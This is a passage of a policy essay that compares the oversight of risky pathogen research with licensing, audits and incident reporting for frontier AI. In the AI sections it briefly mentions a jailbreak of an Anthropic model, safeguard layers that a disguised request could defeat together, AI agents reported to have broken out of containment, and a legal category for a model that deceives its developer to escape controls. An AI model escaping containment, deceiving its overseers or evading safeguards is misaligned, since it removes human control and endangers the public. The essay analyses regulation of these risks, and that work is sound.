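| Risky Research Review Act (not law) | Independent board, whose decision binds agencies | High-risk life sciences research | Not covered |

The 2014 pause came a few months after the CDC's accidents with anthrax and bird flu. Under the 2017 framework, reviewers looked at plans to enhance a pathogen that was likely both to spread uncontrollably and to cause serious illness or death. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) urged the government to publish its reviews in advance and to require senior officials to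 sign off on each approval.

The 2024 policy merged the framework with older rules on dual-use research, which is meant to do good but has results or materials that could also cause serious harm. In May 2025, as the policy was taking effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended some of this research and called for a replacement policy.

Under the new policy, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, an experiment falls under the ban if it could do serious damage to society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

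- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resistant to drugs or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

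If it is only possible that an experiment will lead to one of these outcomes, a new review body must first consider whether it belongs in the banned class. Scientists make the initial judgement themselves and attest to it in writing. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that an experiment raises no concern. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose existing federal funding and access to new life sciences grants for up to five years. The policy does not ban designing a virus on a computer, but its rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make one.

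*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), calls this a "single, clear standard". But the ban depends on distinguishing a "substantial risk" of an outcome from a merely "non-trivial" likelihood, and the policy gives no number for either. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The 2025 order had already stopped 40 projects. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

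Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance, although another passage of the policy sets the guidance deadline in January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both are in place. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to form their own review committees.

A company that takes no federal money is largely outside the system, apart from the registration rules for select agents. The government encourages it to follow the policy and warns that refusing may count against it if it later applies for funds. The government acknowledges in the policy that stopping all such research would take a new law.

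The Risky Research Review Act would not close that gap, but it would take funding decisions away from the agencies that pay for the research. According to Congress Docket, its board would be an independent agency that decides whether other agencies may fund a project. The 2026 review body, which the funding agencies set up, only makes recommendations. In *Risky Research Review Bill*, Wain-Hobson supported an earlier version of the Act because virologists had failed to govern themselves. That version gave the board nine members, including five scientists and two national security experts from outside government, and let it halt research already under way.

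A Senate committee approved the current bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025 (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). In August 2026, Modern Action still listed it as waiting for a full Senate vote. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Two estimates of the pandemic risk

How strict these rules should be depends partly on how likely the research is to start a pandemic. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates this risk from infections reported by American laboratories that handled select agents. From 2004 to 2010, there were four infections at biosafety level 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. The paper assumes a 5 to 60% chance that one infected worker would set off uncontrolled spread,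 which gives each laboratory a 0.01 to 0.12% chance of starting a pandemic each year.

They put the death toll of such a pandemic between 2 million and 1.4 billion. Multiplying the lowest death toll by the lowest probability gives an average of 200 deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work, and multiplying the highest figures gives well over a million. *Gain-of-Function Research* repeats a published range that starts at 2,000, but that figure combines the lower death toll with the higher probability.

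Ron Fouchier, who ran one of the two bird flu projects, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, calculated in a 2015 reply that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else less than once every 33 billion years. That rate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper estimate, and seven adjustments account for the whole difference.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
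|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, per worker | 14 | None in 70,000 worker-years; ten workers in his laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | 65% effectiveness of flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 | 80% effectiveness |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing earlier studies |
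| Quarantine | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 to one or none |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Ferret experiments |

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of 10 for containment arbitrary and found no data to support the factor of 100 for quarantine. They thought vaccines and drugs would cut the amount of virus a worker spreads by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. Removing the first two factors and using 8 for the third would shorten Fouchier's estimate of 33 billion years to about 2.6 million.

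They also questioned Fouchier's starting rate, which he calculated by dividing infections by the number of people with permission to enter a laboratory, some of whom may hardly ever go in. One federal institute that recorded working hours had three infections in 634,500 hours at level 3, or about a 1% risk for each full-time year. That is more than 600 times Fouchier's rate, although three infections are too few for a precise estimate. Many of the workers behind the 0.2% figure already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so subtracting their benefit counts it twice.

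More seriously, Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards together as if each would have to fail separately. In the CDC's 2014 accidents, staff sent out dangerous material because they believed it was harmless. The people who received it had none of the first laboratory's protections, and nobody would have quarantined them. If one infection in 1,000 happens this way, the upper estimate becomes one escape in about 23 million years, 1,400 times as often as Fouchier calculated, even with his own infection rate and his assumption that the virus spreads half as well as pandemic flu.

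The two sides also disagree about how far the ferret results apply to people. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets might spread poorly in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that he had earlier called the virus he made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". They added that his argument weakens the case for doing the research. If only a quarter of the viruses that spread among ferrets were dangerous to people, the pandemic risk would fall by three-quarters, but health officials who used the results to spot threats would be wrong three times out of four.

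Fouchier's other defence is that natural flu pandemics happen about every 30 years, so the next one will almost certainly come from nature. That may well be true, but it justifies adding to the risk only if the research makes natural pandemics rarer or less deadly.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a later and much more detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. That assessment put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States between 0.002% and 0.1%. The top of that range is still fifty times the bottom, but both ends are far above what Fouchier's figure would imply.

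### The rule of three

Accident records cannot settle the disagreement, because even a long run of safe years is compatible with a substantial risk. If the chance of an accident is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which is 5% when pn is about 3. After n years without an accident, the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

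For his first adjustment, Fouchier argued that no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years meant a risk below 1 in 2,044. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that, under the rule, the upper limit is 3 in 2,044, or 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% they had used.

Showing that a laboratory's yearly risk of causing a pandemic is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic. In 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. Those 14 laboratories would need more than 2,100 years to accumulate 30,000 laboratory-years.

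A decade without a pandemic from those 14 laboratories would be weak evidence that they were safe. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic every year, the chance that none would do so in ten years would be 98.6%. If the risk were ten times as high, that chance would still be 87%. The record could therefore look the same with or without a rule that cut the risk by 90%, and millions of people might have died by the time there were enough accidents to measure the rule's effect.

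Regulators can count infections and near misses instead, since these are more common. That would improve the estimate of how often infections occur, but the chance that an infection becomes a pandemic would still be an assumption. The rule of three also works only if someone notices every accident. Many high-containment laboratories do not routinely test their workers' blood for signs of past infection, so they may have missed infections in some of the years that appeared safe.

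### Would heavy penalties end the research?

If the record cannot show whether a rule works, the case for it depends more on how scientists are likely to respond. Some people argue that heavy penalties would amount to a ban. Drug companies accept strict regulation because they can make money by complying, but few scientists do gain-of-function work for profit. Large fines, the threat of prison and constant scrutiny would lead them to study something else. On this view, anyone who wants the research to continue more safely should also reward discoveries that help prevent pandemics. People who want the research to stop could favour the penalties for the same reason.

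Others reply that the law regulates researchers more lightly than other industries, and that researchers underestimate the difference. Banks must check their customers for signs of money laundering, and regulators can fine a bank for checking too little even if it never meant to help a criminal. Governments could make companies that sell laboratory equipment, chemicals and animals check their customers too. These companies can usually afford a fine that would bankrupt a small laboratory. The checks would also cover privately funded research, which grant conditions don't apply to.

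Fines could make suppliers too cautious, because they gain almost nothing when an experiment succeeds. Suppose a company makes $400 from an order but faces a $1 million fine if the buyer uses it for a banned experiment. It would refuse any customer with more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of doing so, however valuable the research might be. Banks also turn away honest customers, often poor people and immigrants, and governments accept this as a drawback of the rules. Refusing supplies to vaccine researchers could do much more harm. An official approval for each experiment would reduce the problem, because a supplier would only have to check that the approval was genuine.

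Penalties probably wouldn't end the research, because scientists gain publications, grants and reputation from it even if they make no profit. American research on anthrax and Ebola kept growing after the government tightened its rules in 2002, although a surge in funding helped. But five years without federal life sciences grants could end an academic career, so cautious scientists may avoid even permitted work that is close to what the rules forbid. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told reporters that the 2026 policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research, according to Huxiu.

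Scientists' own judgement is not a reliable substitute for rules either, because they can misjudge risk much as overconfident pilots do. Wain-Hobson cites a 2013 study which found that scientists tend to overestimate the benefits of their work and underestimate its risks.

### Certifying a researcher or approving an experiment

A pilot-style certificate for researchers could test whether they can work in a sealed cabinet, deal with a spill and confirm that the pathogen in a sample is dead before sending it to someone else. It could also require vaccination and a minimum number of supervised hours in a high-containment laboratory. Fouchier reports that his laboratory admits only experienced, trained staff, has them work in pairs when handling animals and checks that the staff's antibody levels stay high. An outside examiner could make sure other laboratories do the same.

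Such a test would probably prevent some infections, since many follow mistakes in procedure, but it would not prevent all of them. Lipsitch and Inglesby quote a specialist who warned that even the most experienced workers sometimes cut corners and that anyone can be tired or distracted.

A researcher's skill lowers the chance of an accident but not the harm if the virus escapes. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is an average of 200 deaths per laboratory-year. If certification made a pandemic ten times less likely, the average would still be 20 deaths per laboratory-year. The experiment would have to save more lives than that to be worth doing, and no test of the researcher can show whether it would.

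Greater skill could even increase the danger of misuse, because a better scientist is more likely to succeed in making a virus that spreads and to describe the method clearly enough for others to copy. The Gryphon assessment judged the risk of deliberate misuse to be about as serious as the risk of an accident.

Aviation also regulates the person and the activity separately. A private pilot's certificate does not by itself allow its holder to fly in cloud, and tour pilots in Hawaii needed permission to fly low at particular sites. But the FAA could approve a site once for thousands of similar flights, while each new experiment may need its own judgement.

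In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) judge experiments by a test drawn from the Nuremberg Code, a statement of ethics for medical research. An experiment that puts lives at risk should offer benefits that offset the danger and can't be gained more safely. A reviewer applying this test would reject a proposal from even a highly skilled team if a safer method could answer the same question.

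Reviewers may still struggle to compare benefits with risks. The earlier version of the Risky Research Review Act listed eleven things for the board to consider, including whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks. Wain-Hobson, who supported it, conceded that nobody had found a simple, practical way to make that comparison. A board could still reject experiments that have a safer alternative, because doing so does not require a precise estimate of the benefits or the risks.

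American policy is moving towards approving experiments and institutions rather than certifying individual researchers. The 2026 policy holds scientists accountable for how they classify their work but does not test how well they do it. A separate draft from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) would require each institution that NIH supports to promise in writing to follow a broader biosafety policy. NIH would have to approve the promise, which would last four years. Institutions would also have to report infections and any incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4.

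A personal certificate could be a useful addition for ordinary laboratory work, where an accident mostly harms the person who makes the mistake. For an experiment that could start a pandemic, deciding whether anyone should do it matters much more than certifying the person who does it.

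## Licensing and incident reporting for frontier AI

Aviation regulators certify pilots, airlines and aircraft separately. A regulator of frontier AI would have to certify different things, because a model in use has no equivalent of a pilot. A developer first spends months training a model on vast amounts of data, a step known as a training run. It then adjusts and tests the model and sells access to customers, who decide how to use it.

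### What a certificate could cover

| What the regulator certifies | Closest parallel | What this could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Pilot's certificate | Unqualified people running safety tests | Dangers that a skilled team does not foresee |
| Company | Registration of a pathogen laboratory | Weak security and unreported incidents | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
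| Training run | Approval of an experiment | Theft or misuse before release | Abilities that the model gains later |
| Finished model | Certificate for an aircraft design | Release of a model that fails its tests | Use inside the company before release |

Certifying staff seems the least promising option on its own. A pilot's skill affects every flight, but a developer's staff are not present when a customer uses the model. Certifying the company would suit ongoing duties, such as protecting models from theft.

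Governments usually decide which training runs to regulate by the amount of computation each run uses, because a developer can estimate this in advance. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that these thresholds miss a growing share of what models can do. A model can become more capable after training if it makes many attempts at each problem or is connected to software tools. In Ansari's illustration, a model that answers in one pass needs 10²⁶ training operations to gain an ability, while one that tries repeatedly might need only 10²⁴. The second model would fall below both thresholds.

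Ansari therefore looks at ways to regulate models in use, mainly through the companies that run them for customers. Of 20 methods for monitoring, checking or restricting use, 15 rely on technology already on the market. None would be adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

### One model's path to approval

*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the FAA's process for approving new aircraft designs. It outlines a new federal regulator that would follow each large model through five stages.

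1. **Planning.** The developer reports how much computing it intends to use. Training runs above 10²⁶ operations need certification, and smaller ones are normally exempt.
2. **Before training.** The developer describes the model, predicts how capable it will be at several points during training, and sets out its safety and security measures. A board of officials and independent experts checks the plan and authorises the run.
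3. **Training.** The developer tests partly trained versions against its predictions. Meanwhile, the developer and the regulator agree on the requirements for release and on tests for each one.
4. **Testing.** The developer carries out the tests. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, without saying in advance which ones. If the model passes, the board states where and how the developer may release it.
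5. **After release.** The regulator inspects the company, and the developer reports harm and near misses. They test the model again as people find new ways to use it.

If a model matched the best existing one a third of the way through training, the board could stop the run. A regulator that examined only finished models might not learn about the model until months later, when thieves could already have copied it.

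The hardest step is agreeing on the requirements. The FAA can require a twin-engine airliner to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% after take-off, and a test flight can measure that. No comparable test could show that a model will never help someone make a weapon. *Certified Safe* accepts that some requirements would have to be abstract and warns that very specific ones could create an "illusion of safety assurance".

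It also relies on aviation's safety record, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, a figure that predates the January 2025 collision near Washington. But American aircraft used in interstate commerce have needed federal certificates since 1927, long before airline deaths fell so low, so certification alone can't explain the later improvement. Stricter standards may have contributed.

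### The American framework and the order against Anthropic

No US law requires approval for an AI model. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary system. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

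The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several possible gaps. Developers might refuse to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The tests concern cyberattacks, so a model that is dangerous for another reason, such as its knowledge of biology, might not qualify as a covered model.

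On 12 June the Commerce Department, acting under different powers, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026), and the company planned to begin restoring access the next day.

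Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It said the demonstration the company had seen revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other companies' models could also find. If so, the suspension removed little danger. But Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play the problem down, and the government had not published its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

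Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the website Lawfare. He argues this more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch. Conner argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" if companies fear punishment for refusing.

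OpenAI might have agreed to the delay without that threat, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news", which suggests some reluctance. Critics whose politics differ from Conner's reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as, in practice, an involuntary system of preapproval.

Officials finished the detailed framework in the summer but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents, and in October the government told it that all 30 relevant records were exempt from disclosure. The records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

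A pilot who fails a flying test can find out what the standard was, and outsiders can argue that it should change. There is good reason to keep some AI tests secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them. But if the standard is also unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the government applies it consistently, or compare models that passed with models that failed.

The AI developer Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. One proposal is for Congress to exempt an AI regulator from some of the usual administrative procedures so that it can keep up with the technology. The dispute over the framework shows the drawback of such an exemption, because those procedures normally require an agency to publish and explain its rules.

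### What developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice adds detail to that requirement.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
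| Harm that counts | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; any harm from a catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
| Incidents that count without such harm | A model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Serious security breaches, including theft of a model (under the voluntary code) |
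| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the code) |
| Public data | First yearly summary due in 2027 | No regular totals required |

California's frontier AI law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incidents that developers must report under the law exclude most near misses. If thieves copied a frontier model, for example, the law would not require the developer to tell the state until somebody was hurt. The state therefore gets little warning of accidents, as an aviation regulator would if airlines reported only crashes.

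There is no official accident record to study yet. California's first summary may contain very few incidents or none, but that would be weak evidence of safety because the definition of an incident excludes so much.

Some developers choose to disclose incidents. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* includes a video about a hacking incident that Anthropic revealed, "the fourth of its kind". As with laboratory reports, a higher count may only reflect greater honesty. After several AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of the systems meant to contain them, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for compulsory reporting, with the power to investigate serious incidents.

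### Do developers already want safety?

AI developers give up some sales for safety. Anthropic says many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked too much. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks, although this put some customers off.

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It said society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with the risks of AI (quoted in Reece, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the signatories, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

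In November, Amodei (2026) went further, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developer intends. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

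Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that a six-week delay by Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Competition probably explains much of the difference. Suppose Anthropic would have reached a dangerous capability a week before its nearest rival. If Anthropic waits six weeks, the rival gets there first, and the capability arrives only one week later than it would have without the delay.

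This estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how many accidents they cause. Six weeks of security work could still stop someone from stealing the model, even if a rival soon has one just as capable. The forecasters also want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. They think making the risks very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China.

The claim that developers already want safety is partly true, but one careful company can't slow the others down. Dario Amodei now wants legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to pace development. Some critics suspect that established companies favour such rules because they would burden smaller rivals.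 That may be part of the motive, but the motive doesn't determine whether the rules would prevent accidents.

Developers that tried to slow down together without a law might face claims under competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

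Public statements of support do not prove an agreement, so the subscribers may well lose. The risk of a lawsuit could still make companies more cautious about coordinating. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition lawyers and other experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Airlines have long agreed to share safety data, but a joint slowdown by AI developers would go further because it would keep products from customers. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid this problem, since the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

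### What researchers borrow from aviation

Higgins wants AI companies to share their near misses as airlines do. Pilots have some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes to NASA. California bars retaliation against employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but it does not waive penalties for a developer that reports its own mistake. A waiver could encourage more reports, although it would give little incentive to a developer that did not expect a penalty.

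AI also has no independent accident investigator like the NTSB. If a model approved under the American framework caused a disaster, the agencies that reviewed it might have to examine their own decision.

Outside audits are closer to existing practice. The FAA's own pilots repeat some of a manufacturer's test flights. Anthropic says that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. But Anthropic could decide what to do about the findings, whereas an auditor under the *Certified Safe* proposal could stop the release.

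Numerical risk limits are harder to transfer to frontier AI. Under FAA guidance, a failure likely to destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

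AI developers also use several layers of protection, but they lack reliable failure rates for each layer, and the layers may not be independent. A disguised request that gets past the model could also get past the filter checking its answers. Multiplying the failure rates would then make the system look far safer than it is, as it may have done in Fouchier's estimate of the risk from his bird flu research. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a way to defeat all of an AI model's safeguards.

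### Why the comparison with aviation may fail

An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, so its manufacturer can learn from millions of flights. In 2024, *Certified Safe* estimated that AI developers released a new generation of models every one or two years. Developers also adjust models after release, and under the proposal they would have to repeat some of the tests each time. Even an unaltered model can become more capable, as many did at once when researchers discovered that asking models to reason step by step improved their answers.

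A model also has much more varied uses than an aircraft. Anthropic describes the jailbreak behind the June order as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a program's code and fix its flaws. Security staff do this every day to protect their systems, but an attacker could use the flaws the model finds to break in. A certificate could limit who may use a model for such work, but it would be difficult to permit the defensive use and forbid the attack by testing the model alone.

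The most basic difficulty in judging the rules is that AI has no agreed accident rate. In aviation, flight hours measure exposure fairly well. For AI, exposure could mean the number of users, the number of conversations or the hours agents work, and these may grow at very different speeds.

Suppose reported incidents double in a year, from 10 to 20, while conversations triple and agents' working hours grow by half. Incidents per conversation fall by a third, but incidents per working hour rise by a third. A regulator could cite the first rate to claim that its rule had succeeded, or the second to claim that it had failed. Incidents per working hour would probably be the better measure for hacking by agents, while incidents per conversation might be better for dangerous advice.

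It can also be hard to decide whether an incident was an AI accident. If a criminal steals money using a convincing email written by a model, the model may have made the crime possible, or it may only have saved the criminal time. Investigators would need a consistent way to tell the difference before they could compare incident counts from year to year.

Even with a good measure, regulators would learn little about the risk of catastrophe for a long time. If developers released 30 frontier models without a catastrophe, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per release at about 10%. That calculation also assumes that all the models are equally dangerous, which is unlikely if each is more capable than the last.
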